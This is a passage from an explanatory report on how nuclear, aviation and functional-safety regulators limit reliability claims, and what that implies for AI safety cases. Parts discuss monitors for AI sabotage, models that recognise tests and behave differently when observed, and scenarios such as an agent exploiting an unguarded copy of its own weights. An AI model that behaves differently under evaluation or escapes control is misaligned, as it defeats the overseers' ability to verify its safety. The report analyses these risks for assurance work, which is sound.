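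An AI developer might build a monitor to flag sabotage by AI agents, testing it first on recorded transcripts, then on staged attacks in a copy of the developer's own network, and finally on agents doing real work for its staff. These steps look roughly like levels 4, 6 and 7. Two monitors could both complete them even if one misses one attack in ten and the other misses one in a thousand. A reviewer deciding whether to let the agents run unattended needs the miss rate, which the level doesn't include.

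Integration is another weak point. Developers rate technologies one at a time, while many failures come from the connections between them, as with the Airborne Laser and its aiming equipment. Seven technologies can form up to 21 pairs. The Army's Future Combat Systems, a planned family of vehicles and weapons on one network, had 44 critical technologies and so up to 946 pairs. (It had bigger problems as well. Halfway through its schedule, 42 of the 44 were still immature, and the Pentagon later cancelled it.)

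To account for integration, researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed in 2006 to rate each connection between technologies on an integration readiness scale and combine those ratings with the ordinary readiness levels into one score for the whole system. Several programs have used the method, though it has a much shorter record than the original scale. The combined score still doesn't provide the missing probability.

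Assigning a level also requires judgement. iNEMI's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a guide from an electronics industry body, describes a level as a subjective but expert view. Experts can disagree about whether a test environment was "relevant", and GAO found that organizations use the word differently. People also have reasons to rate a technology generously. Contractors tend to be optimistic about maturity before they have won the contract, and program managers may accept an immature technology because its promised performance attracts funding. Some agencies calculate the level from a standard questionnaire, which makes ratings easier to repeat, but some experts consulted by GAO thought that it encourages people to tick boxes instead of thinking.

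Ratings also go out of date. Experts told GAO that a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. Further testing can lower it, as happened with one technology on a weather satellite program. Even a part that has flown for years can lose its rating if engineers put it in a new environment or use it in a new way. It then becomes a critical technology again, and they must demonstrate it afresh.

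This last problem is severe for AI. The hypothetical monitor might reach level 7 with one model but lose that rating when the developer switches to a more capable model that fails in unfamiliar ways, as OpenAI's model for long tasks did in July 2026.

### A version for machine learning

Software has always fit the scale awkwardly. Assessors can judge a missile's software by watching the missile, but a standalone program has no physical object to observe. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, an archived page from NASA's Earth science technology office, acknowledges that information systems need more precise categories.

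*Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) supplies a set for software that learns from data. It has ten levels:

- Levels 0 to 2 are research, from a first idea to a proof of principle in a test setting.
- At levels 3 and 4, engineers rewrite the research code as sounder software and show that it works on real data for a real application.
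- At level 5 the work passes from researchers to a product team.
- Levels 6 to 8 cover building the application, connecting it to the data and systems around it, and testing it for release.
- Level 9 is deployment, when the team has to keep watching for changes in the data that could spoil the model's performance.

Moving from one level to the next requires a review. Fellow researchers do the early reviews, and engineers, product managers and others join as the work approaches release. The team also keeps a short document, called a TRL card, that records the requirements, the tests done so far and the known weaknesses, so that people who join later can see the basis for the rating.

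The biggest departure from NASA's scale is that moving back to an earlier level is a normal part of the process. Lavin and colleagues call this a switchback. Engineers may discover a gap when they combine components and return one of them to an earlier level, or reviewers may send part of the system back. The process also has built-in return routes from level 4 to level 2 and from level 9 to level 4. This suits machine learning, where a model can get worse with no change to its code because the world no longer resembles its training data.

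Lavin and colleagues support their scheme with example projects in fields such as medicine and particle physics, not with a comparison of outcomes like GAO's. Their scheme, like the original scale, also assumes that developers know what the system is for. GAO explains that assessors can't rate a technology beyond the lowest levels without knowing the system and the environment in which it will work, and that rating it for every possible use may be infeasible. A general-purpose AI model has millions of users who keep finding new uses for it, so a single readiness level for a frontier model would mean very little. A developer could perhaps rate one safeguard in one setting, such as the monitor on its own network.

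### The case for a shared language

Tony Strazisar, a senior technologist at NASA, defends the scale more modestly, as a commonly understood way to explain to partners how mature a technology is. Such a shared measure is useful to policymakers. In 2010, GAO found that the US Department of Energy had no standard terms or benchmarks for maturity, so it could not tell policymakers how far two key technologies for cutting carbon dioxide emissions from coal plants had progressed. As a result, they could not judge how much more money the technologies would need.

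A common scale can also protect managers inside a program who are under pressure to accept an unproven component. They can cite a published rule and an outside team's rating, which is easier than relying on their own doubts.

Readiness levels work as a common language only if people can trace a level back to the tests behind it. GAO therefore wants each assessment report to describe the article tested, the test conditions, and how those conditions differed from real use. If the assessors and the program manager can't agree on a level, the report should set out both views, with the evidence for each.

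## How do safety regulators tie permitted claims to the stage of a project?

Cost classes and readiness levels mostly protect budgets. Safety regulators also have to make decisions about unfinished projects, and they limit the danger in two ways, both used by nuclear regulators. Under staged approval, a regulator lets a project proceed one step at a time and demands a fuller safety argument at each step. A regulator can also put a confidence ceiling on reliability figures, whatever the applicant has calculated.

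### Permission to build, then permission to operate

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can license a power reactor in two steps or through a combined licence. In the two-step route, the company first submits a preliminary safety analysis report and applies for a construction permit. When the design is final, it submits a final safety analysis report and applies for an operating licence.

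The company may not have finished the design when it applies for the permit, and some safety features may still need research. A regulation known as 10 CFR 50.35, which FindLaw reproduces, allows the NRC to issue the permit anyway if it makes four findings:

- The applicant has described the proposed design, including the main engineering criteria and safety features.
- Any missing technical information can reasonably wait, and the applicant will supply it in the final report.
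- The applicant has identified every safety feature that needs research and will carry out a program reasonably designed to answer the open safety questions.
- There is "reasonable assurance" that the applicant will answer those questions by the latest date for completing construction, and that the plant can run at that site without undue risk to the public.

The NRC has to find reasonable assurance before it grants a construction permit and again before it grants an operating licence. It attaches no probability to the phrase at either stage, but the claim changes. For the permit, the applicant has to show that it can build a safe plant of this kind, and for the licence, that the final design is safe. The permit doesn't approve the safety of individual design features unless the applicant asks for that, so it mainly lets the applicant start building.

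A recent example is Kemmerer Unit 1, a reactor that TerraPower is developing in Wyoming. Its coolant is liquid sodium, while most power reactors use water. According to the NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025), the application listed seven subjects that needed more research, including the performance of the air cooling system, the grapple that moves fuel inside the reactor vessel, and the heat exchangers between the sodium and a molten salt. The heat exchangers were still at the conceptual stage, and TerraPower had yet to work out how to prevent the sodium and salt from reacting.

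The staff recommended the permit with six conditions, three of them about research. TerraPower must report every year on the sodium and salt work and on how its materials hold up in service. By the end of 2026, it must also deliver a full assessment of how the materials could degrade. The staff call all six conditions "confirmatory" because the staff could make the required findings without waiting for the results. TerraPower expects to finish construction by 28 February 2031, which is also the deadline for answering the open questions.

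The preliminary risk analysis was also incomplete, as it estimated the frequency of accidents that begin with faults inside the plant but left earthquakes, internal fires, floods and high winds for the final report. For earthquakes, the staff looked at consequences instead of frequency. They considered what would happen if several systems failed together and estimated the radiation dose, assuming nothing reduced it. As a result, the company revised its earthquake protection for some equipment and for pipes containing sodium. When AI developers can't estimate how likely a safeguard is to fail, they could likewise assume that it fails and ask how much harm would follow.

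At the operating stage, a company with an unconventional reactor must demonstrate the performance of its safety features, individually and together, through analysis, tests, experience or a combination of these. This requirement doesn't apply to construction permits. However, NRC's *Research and Development*, a draft chapter of the staff's evaluation, explains that the staff checked whether the planned research gave TerraPower a clear path to meeting it. An early safety case can therefore be useful even when it proves little about the finished system, provided it shows how the developer will get the missing evidence.

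The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, supported the permit. It also listed issues that would need special attention at the operating stage, such as proof that the passive cooling works and the size of the safety margins. The NRC has since issued the permit.

Postponing these questions is tolerable because a reactor under construction contains no nuclear fuel. If the research fails, the company loses money but nobody is exposed to radiation. Frontier AI has no equally safe development stage because, as METR argues, a model can cause harm during training and internal use.

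### When the owner has already spent the money

A weakness of staged approval is that construction can begin before the regulator knows whether the plant can run safely. The US Supreme Court considered such a case in 1961. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had permitted a company to build, but not operate, an experimental type of power reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. The Commission's own safety advisers had warned in 1956 that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely there. Three labor unions argued that the Commission had to settle that question before construction began.

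The U.S. Supreme Court (1961) upheld the permit, which required the company to show reasonable assurance of safety in its final hazards report before it could operate the reactor. Justice William Douglas dissented, fearing that once an owner had invested millions in a finished plant, the momentum would favor the owner over the public.

The reactor, Fermi 1, later received its operating licence. In October 1966 a piece of metal came loose and blocked the flow of sodium, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The metal belonged to a lining the builders had added late in the project as an extra safety measure. No significant radiation escaped, and the reactor ran again from 1970 until 1972. The accident shows why a final safety review has to cover late additions, including those intended to make the system safer, though it doesn't prove that Douglas was right about momentum.

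An AI company that has spent heavily on a training run would face similar pressure. A rule that lets it train first and settle the safety questions later works only if the regulator is willing to keep a finished model out of use.

The NRC is now trying to license reactors faster. Part 53, its new licensing framework, keeps the sequence of a construction permit followed by an operating licence, according to eCFR's *Construction permits*. In July 2026 the agency proposed letting developers start work before they have a permit on parts of a plant that have no safety significance, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*.

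*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes an October 2026 rule that lets applicants reuse test data from demonstration reactors run under the Departments of Energy and War, provided they identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Assessors who assign technology readiness levels similarly compare test conditions with real use. For AI, an equivalent rule would let developers reuse evidence from an earlier model if they explained how the new model differed.

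### The British sequence of reports

In Britain, a nuclear operator needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the licence requires an adequate safety case. The operator develops the case through a series of reports, typically a preliminary report for the early design, then others before construction, commissioning and operation. ONR can set hold points that the operator may not pass without ONR's consent.

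According to the consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), an early safety case is mostly a statement of intentions, claims and principles. By the time the plant operates, the case should support those claims with developed arguments and evidence. At every stage, it should also take account of earlier and later stages, including decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues want something close to this for AI, with a single safety case that grows with the system.

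A reactor vendor can also ask for a Generic Design Assessment before anyone has chosen a site. ONR examines the design in steps of increasing detail, alongside the environmental regulators. If ONR is satisfied, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which a future operator can use in its safety case. The operator still needs a site licence and permission to build.

ONR treats open questions more strictly than the American rule does. In December 2011, it gave Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor an interim confirmation with 51 issues outstanding, which Westinghouse had to resolve before ONR would consider allowing construction of the parts important to nuclear safety. ONR gave final confirmation in March 2017, after Westinghouse had paused the work for several years. ONR leaves less serious matters for the future operator to settle. An AI regulator would need a similar way to separate questions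 that must be resolved before work proceeds from those that can wait.

The Ministry of Defence follows a similar pattern for military equipment. A project traditionally produces a preliminary safety case once it has defined the requirements, an interim one after the initial design, and an operational one before the equipment enters service. The ministry is both customer and user, so it decides whether to accept the risk, with advice from an independent safety auditor on larger projects. Feakins and colleagues dispute a claim in the AI literature that the ministry's 1997 standards required only one compelling safety case, after which testing could stop. They point out that the armed forces keep reassessing equipment until they retire it.

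### A ceiling on claims for software

None of these stages limits the reliability figures that a company may put in its safety case. ONR has separate limits for computer-based systems. They apply to the probability that a system fails when it has to act, for example when it should shut down an overheating reactor. The figures below come from ONR's guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023).

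| Claim | Best figure normally allowed | What could justify a better one |
|---|---|---|
| One computer-based system, with no special justification | About 3 failures in 10 demands | Evidence of high-quality development and independent checks |
| Several low-grade systems counted together in one accident sequence | About 1 failure in 10 demands | Treating each as a full safety system, with the evidence that requires |
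| One computer-based safety system with the strongest current justification | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | Future advances in software engineering, if ONR accepts the case |

The first limit gives the operator almost no credit for installing the system. ONR chose it so that anyone claiming even 1 failure in 10 demands would clearly have to justify the figure. The second limit prevents an operator from multiplying several weak claims into a strong one, since the same software fault might disable several systems at once.

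To go beyond the first limit, the operator needs two kinds of evidence. The first, which ONR calls "production excellence", is evidence that the supplier followed accepted standards, managed quality properly and tested every function, with people outside the design team checking the results. If inspectors find weaknesses in this work, the operator has to compensate with further work aimed at those weaknesses.

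The second is "independent confidence building", in which a team independent of the supplier examines the finished software and how the supplier made it, preferably using different methods from the supplier's. The team may also run statistical tests, which imitate the demands the system will face in use. ONR says it takes about 46,000 such tests without a failure to demonstrate a rate of 1 failure in 10,000 demands with 99% confidence. Strong evidence of one kind can reduce how much the operator needs of the other, but ONR expects both to be sound.

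If the independent team finds many faults, the operator must correct them, review the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. By this standard, an AI developer could not keep making its original claim after only blocking each successful attack that outside testers found.

ONR normally expects operators to support these figures with 95–99% confidence. The ceiling therefore sets both the bound and the confidence. Best estimates are still usual in the separate risk analysis for the whole plant, where consistently pessimistic figures could distort the comparison between accidents.

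The operator makes the claim, and ONR's inspectors judge whether the evidence supports it. The guide isn't law, so inspectors can accept another approach if the operator justifies it. The ceiling on claims formally depends on the kind of evidence and the system's complexity. In practice it also depends on the development phase, because the independent checks should normally cover only the finished product. During design, an operator can set a *target* of 1 failure in 1,000 demands and agree with ONR on how to demonstrate it, but most of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

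That distinction between a target and a claim would be useful for AI. Before training, a developer could set a safety target for a model, and a reviewer could assess the developer's plan for showing that the model meets it, without either of them treating the target as already met.

The limit of 1 in 10,000 is a judgement about what current methods can support, and it could be too strict for a very simple program. It also affects how plants are designed. In 2009, British regulators objected to the control systems of the EPR, the French-designed reactor now under construction at Hinkley Point, partly because its safety relied so heavily on two complex computer-based systems. The designers reduced the reliability they claimed for those systems and added a simpler backup that contains no software. ONR's guide now similarly recommends that, for the most important safety functions, a plant that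 needs two different safety systems should have no more than one that uses a computer.

### When backups fail together

A company can often improve its calculated reliability by adding a backup. Suppose that each of two identical pumps fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together once in a million demands:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

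But the pumps may share a design fault, or a technician may make the same mistake on both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) generally limits claims to no better than one such failure in 100,000 demands, and complex or novel equipment may warrant a higher failure rate. The operator could therefore claim at best a tenth of the reliability calculated by multiplication. To claim more, it would usually have to add equipment that works differently. As with software, the operator makes the argument and ONR judges it, and the limit depends more on the equipment and the evidence than on the project's phase.

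Software backups are especially vulnerable to failing along with the main system, because identical programs contain identical faults. SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, describes an air traffic control server that shut down after a software fault. Its backup ran the same software and shut down too, which disrupted up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. The same problem could arise if an AI developer used one copy of a model to monitor another. The two copies' chances of missing the same kind of sabotage would not be independent, so multiplying their miss rates would greatly underestimate the chance that both miss it.

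### How IEC 61508 caps a calculated failure rate

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in many industries. It grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a system that acts only occasionally, SIL 1 means it fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times when needed. Each further level is ten times stricter, so a SIL 4 system fails between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 times.

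A good calculated failure rate is necessary for a given level but doesn't by itself justify claiming it. The standard also limits the claim according to the system's architecture, using two measures. The first is how many hardware faults the system can tolerate and still do its job. The second is the safe failure fraction (SFF), which IGEM, a professional body for gas engineers, defines as

$$SFF = \frac{\text{safe failures} + \text{diagnosed dangerous failures}}{\text{all safe and dangerous failures}}$$

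A safe failure might shut down a machine unnecessarily. A dangerous failure leaves the safety system unable to act, but built-in diagnostics may detect it in time for someone to respond. The 2010 edition of the standard sets these limits for complex components, such as microprocessors, whose failure modes engineers don't fully understand:

| Safe failure fraction | Tolerates no faults | Tolerates one fault | Tolerates two faults |
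|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | No claim allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Simple components with well-understood failures usually qualify for one level higher.

Suppose that, out of every 100 failures of a complex sensor, 40 are safe, 40 are dangerous but diagnosed, and 20 are dangerous and undiagnosed. The safe failure fraction is 80%. A single sensor can then support only a SIL 1 claim, even if the manufacturer calculates that it will fail only once in 2,000 demands, which is within the SIL 3 range. The limit would rise to SIL 2 if the manufacturer improved the diagnostics until the fraction reached 90%, or if the plant installed a second sensor so that the system still worked when either one failed.

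The 2010 edition also offers an alternative route for companies with good failure data from real use. They must have at least 90% confidence in the data, and the higher levels still require some fault tolerance. A further restriction covers mistakes in design and software, which hardware failure rates don't capture. Developers who used methods suitable only for SIL 2 normally can't claim SIL 3 for a single component, however rarely its hardware fails.

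Companies apply the limits themselves, and assessors check the results, with more independence at higher levels. *IEC61508 Overall Safety Requirements and their Allocation Document for PSS0*, from the Swedish research facility ESS, assesses the probability of failure and the architecture separately. The limits depend on the design and the kind of evidence. The development phase matters only indirectly, because companies can't collect data from real use until after release.

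A fixed formula is easier to check than an inspector's judgement, but also easier to exploit. Suppose the sensor's manufacturer adds parts that cause 100 extra safe failures for every 100 original failures. The safe failure fraction rises from 80% to 90%, because 180 of every 200 failures are now safe or diagnosed. The formula now permits a SIL 2 claim, although the sensor has just as many undiagnosed dangerous failures as before and shuts down the plant unnecessarily far more often. A ceiling on AI safety claims would have the same problem if it depended on something like the number of tests passed, since developers could add easy tests.

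### An early assessment that the design outgrew

Staged approval and a ceiling on software claims could each miss a mistake about what the system could do. Boeing made such a mistake with MCAS, a software function on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

In its early assessment, Boeing assumed that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. It judged that pilots could handle a false activation, so MCAS could rely on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but it did not change its view of the hazard. Some of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) engineers responsible for approving the level of risk did not know about the change. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017.

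In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call the crashes an egregious example of a familiar problem. They report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The failures came from earlier work, such as identifying hazards and deciding what the software should do. MCAS did what its designers had specified, so limiting claims about software reliability would not have exposed the error.

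AI developers can go beyond what an assessment covered in the same way if they give an approved model more tools or let it work longer without supervision. Even if the model itself didn't change, the original argument about how much harm it could do would no longer apply.

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time they showed a dangerously high angle. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to give the FAA more information about safety-critical systems, including later design changes that would materially alter their earlier submissions.

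## How much confidence can the evidence at each stage support?

ONR's figure of 46,000 failure-free tests for a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands comes from a calculation that works equally well for AI. The same calculation limits what a developer can claim from tests alone at any stage.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a developer has built an AI agent that writes and runs code, and wants to know how often it does something seriously harmful without permission, such as deleting a customer's data. Testers give it *n* tasks and see no harmful action. If the true chance of harm is *p* on every task, and the tasks are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

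$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which gives ONR's figure of 46,000. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) uses the same calculation to show that a 1-in-1,000 claim requires 4,602 failure-free tests.

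In an invented schedule for the coding agent, the developer collects ten times as much evidence at each stage:

| Stage | Clean record | Bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before internal deployment | 300 tests | 1 in 100 (1%) |
| Before limited release | 3,000 tests | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) |
| During limited release | 30,000 monitored uses | 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) |

Ten times the evidence makes the bound ten times tighter. The development phase doesn't appear in the formula, so a developer could claim a bound of 1 in 10,000 before release by running 30,000 good tests. The phase still matters because good tests are hard to get until people use the system for real work.

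If the agent does one harmful thing in the 3,000 tests, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the bound loosens to roughly 1 in 630. To get back to 1 in 1,000, the developer would need more than 4,700 tests in total, with no further failures.

The 95% figure means that if the agent's failure rate were worse than 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 tests would reveal at least one failure at least 95% of the time. How confident someone should be that the rate is actually below 1 in 1,000 also depends on what they believed before the tests. After 3,000 tests without a failure, someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would be about 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, while someone who began with good reasons for suspicion would be less sure.

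The bound is also a rate per task, so the number of seriously harmful actions it allows depends on how many tasks the agent does. With a bound of 1 in 10,000, an agent that does a million tasks a day could do something seriously harmful 100 times a day.

### Why testing runs out before the lowest rates

The safety case that Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketched needs a far tighter bound, 1 in 10 million per year. By the same formula, a clean record alone would have to last 30 million years to establish this with 95% confidence.

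Aviation faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system with that failure rate would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

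Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also checked whether developers could show that software meets a reliability target by extrapolating from their progress in fixing bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less.

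Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how long a clean record is likely to continue. For an observer with no other information, they derived the chance that a system with a clean record of length *t*₀ will run for a further time *t* without failing:

$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Similarly, when the coding agent has passed 3,000 tests, the chance that it will complete 30,000 uses without a harmful action is 3,000 divided by 33,000, or about 9%. So a developer who expands use tenfold at each stage, and whose only evidence is the clean record, should expect a failure before the next stage is over. That may be tolerable if the failure is a deleted file that staff can restore, but not if it is a stolen model.

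A developer's own track record can support only limited confidence in its next model. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method that has worked on all *n* previous products and about which nothing else is known. The chance that it works on the next product is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so a company with ten safe models could be about 92% confident in the eleventh. Even that is generous, because the calculation depends on the eleventh model being the same kind of product as the first ten, and companies build new frontier models to do things the old ones couldn't.

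Airliners nevertheless fly safely with software that nobody tested for a billion hours. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) attributes this to the confidence engineers have before testing starts. If careful design and checking justify 95% confidence that the software contains no critical faults, then there is at least a 95% chance that it will never fail critically, however long the fleet flies. Testing only has to address the remaining 5% chance that a critical fault exists. Given that prior confidence, *n* hours of testing without a critical failure make another 10*n* hours without one likely.

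Regulators also initially need assurance only for the first few months and the first few aircraft, rather than for the whole lifetime of the fleet. The operating record can then support wider use. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that with both of these advantages, about 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) sets out a way to keep the risk of mishaps acceptable as such a roll-out grows. Self-driving cars motivated the 2021 version, because nobody can show that they are as safe as a good human driver until they are already in extensive use.

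AI developers can copy the gradual roll-out, but they can't easily justify the confidence it starts from. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works and what its hazards are. Nobody has that understanding of a large neural network. Developers could instead expand in smaller steps. If the next stage is as long as the failure-free record so far, the chance of completing it without a failure is one in two, but if it is ten times as long, the chance is one in eleven.

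In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini call it absurd to apply the same limits to claims about every complex software system. They deny having proposed a fixed limit, though other writers have credited them with one, often 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. In their view, the evidence limits the combination of a claim and the confidence in it, and this limit varies with the system and with what people can find out about it. Their view counts against a confidence ceiling that assigns one number to each development phase, but it is compatible with a ceiling that depends on the evidence.

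### When the tests don't resemble real use

The number of tests required is less of an obstacle for AI than it was for aircraft. Software agents are easy to copy, and running a million copies in parallel would cut Butler and Finelli's testing time to a little over a year. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini had noticed a similar change, as faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They observed that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the people or programs checking the results will spot every failure.

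The 3/*n* bound holds only if the tests are independent, they are a fair sample of real use, the system stays the same, and nobody misses a failure. All four conditions are hard to meet in AI testing.

If an automated grader misses half of the harmful actions, 3,000 tests in which it finds none provide only as much evidence as 1,500 tests graded perfectly. Tests also provide less evidence when they aren't independent. If testers produce 3,000 tasks by rewording 300, and the agent handles all ten wordings of a task alike, the developer learns only about as much as from 300 separate tasks, and can claim a rate of harmful actions below 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000.

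Models also change, often several times between the first test and release. Suppose the agent does one harmful thing in the 3,000 tests and the developer retrains it to stop. The 2,999 successes came from a model that is no longer the candidate for release. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, so confidence in the repaired version has to come from its own long run without failures. A developer will argue that the retraining was too slight to matter, and sometimes this will be right. But that argument then becomes part of the safety case, where it needs supporting evidence and adds uncertainty.

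Reliability also depends on a product's setting, including its users, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a figure for one setting into a figure for another. If one task in 10,000 comes from somebody trying to cause harm, a random sample of 3,000 ordinary tasks has about a 74% chance of containing no such attempt. Testers can stage thousands of attacks to measure the failure rate per staged attack, but they still have to guess how often real attackers will try and how much better they will be. Attackers also copy one another, so once one of them publishes a way past the safeguards, failures rise sharply and a constant rate per task is no longer accurate.

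A problem that aircraft software never posed is that an AI model may recognize a test and behave differently because of it. In 2026 developers' own evaluations found signs that frontier models could tell when someone was testing them, and at least one new release showed more of these signs. Recognizing a test isn't the same as cheating on it, and a model might behave equally well either way. But a safety case has to allow for the possibility, and the cost is easy to work out. If the agent recognizes a fraction *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those, while never mistaking real work for a test, only the remaining tests count:

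$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

If the agent recognizes 90% of 3,000 tests, the developer has the equivalent of 300 unrecognized tests, and the bound weakens from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognizes all of them, the clean record supports no bound on its behaviour in real use. Nobody knows *r*, the share of tests the agent recognizes. Reviewers can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test, but a model can notice this without writing it down, so the count gives only a minimum for *r*.

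The formula is probably too optimistic as well, because it assumes that recognition is random. Tests of the most serious behaviour tend to involve unlikely scenarios, such as an agent finding an unguarded copy of its own weights. If those are the tests a model recognises, the remaining tests mostly cover ordinary mistakes, and running more of them would add little evidence about the most serious behaviour.

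Monitored real use avoids part of this difficulty because the tasks are genuine, but genuine tasks seldom give a system the opportunity to cause a catastrophe. The coding agent's 30,000 monitored uses might support an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on how often it deletes data, yet include no chance to steal something important. The developer has to choose between realistic situations in which little can go wrong and dangerous ones that look staged, and it is hard to see how observing more of one kind can make up for a lack of the other.

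### What doubt does to a bound

All these worries add to the 5% doubt that the formula allows for. A reviewer might accept the arithmetic and still think there is a 10% chance that the tests were materially unrepresentative. Bishop and colleagues calculated how much such doubt weakens the claim.

Suppose an expert is willing to say only one thing about a system: the chance of failure on each demand is no more than *y*, with doubt *x* that this is true. Confidence in the claim is then 1 − *x*. In the worst case consistent with that statement, the failure rate is exactly *y* if the claim is true, and the system fails every time if the claim is false. The overall chance of failure on the next demand is then

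$$y(1-x) + 1 \times x = x + y - xy$$

This is the smallest bound the expert's statement guarantees. For a claim of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, *y* is 0.0001 and *x* is 0.05, so the guaranteed bound is 0.050095, or about 5%, and almost all of it comes from the expert's doubt, *x*. The table applies the formula to the three bounds in the coding agent's schedule.

| Claim bound | Guaranteed at 95% confidence | At 99% | At 99.9% |
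|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.95% | 1.99% | 1.10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.10% | 1.10% | 0.20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.01% | 1.01% | 0.11% |

In the 95% column, tightening the claim a hundredfold improves the guarantee by less than one percentage point. Reducing the doubt, by moving right across the columns, improves it far more. The expert would need 99.91% confidence in a claim of 1 in 10,000 to guarantee 1 in 1,000. Reviewers who see an impressive bound with moderate confidence should therefore focus on the doubt. A rule that only rewarded tighter bounds would encourage developers to tighten their claims when reducing the doubt would help more.

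The worst case is extremely harsh, as Bishop and colleagues say themselves. A system that failed every time would give itself away on the first demand, so a little real experience rules out the most pessimistic possibilities. They calculated how the guarantee improves for an expert who starts with a claim of 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%:

| Failure-free demands seen | Guarantee if 90% confident at the start | If 99% confident at the start |
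|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

Fifty demands without a failure are enough to bring the second expert close to the original claim. This is encouraging for staged release because it suggests a short period of real use can remove a lot of doubt. As before, though, the demands must be representative and someone must notice every failure. The guarantee covers only the next demand. Bishop and colleagues warn against using it to calculate the chance of surviving a lifetime of demands, which has a different worst case.

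No amount of failure-free experience takes either expert below 0.05%, since the original statement gave no reason to believe the system is better than that. An expert can get below that by assigning some probability to the system having no faults. If the second expert puts this at 50%, the guarantee after 1,000 failure-free demands falls to about 0.019%. Bishop and colleagues find such a belief plausible for simple, formally verified software. It would be strange to believe this of a large language model, but perhaps not of a simple safeguard around one, such as a switch that cuts its network connection.

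When doubt about a claim can't be reduced, designers can sometimes make the system's safety depend less on that claim. The computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because the simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim, and the regulators accepted the looser figure. Extensive testing later supported that figure with high confidence. But Bishop and colleagues note that nobody had said how confident the regulators were in either figure, or how confident they needed to be.

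### How doubts add up across an argument

The discussion so far has covered one claim with one doubt. A safety case has many of both, and Barrett and colleagues tried combining them for a small part of a case about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. The claim was that if somebody used the AI for a new type of attack, the developer would detect it and take the system offline within seven days. The confidence numbers below are invented to show how the method works.

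| Part of the argument | Confidence in the claim, given the evidence | Confidence that the evidence is fit to use |
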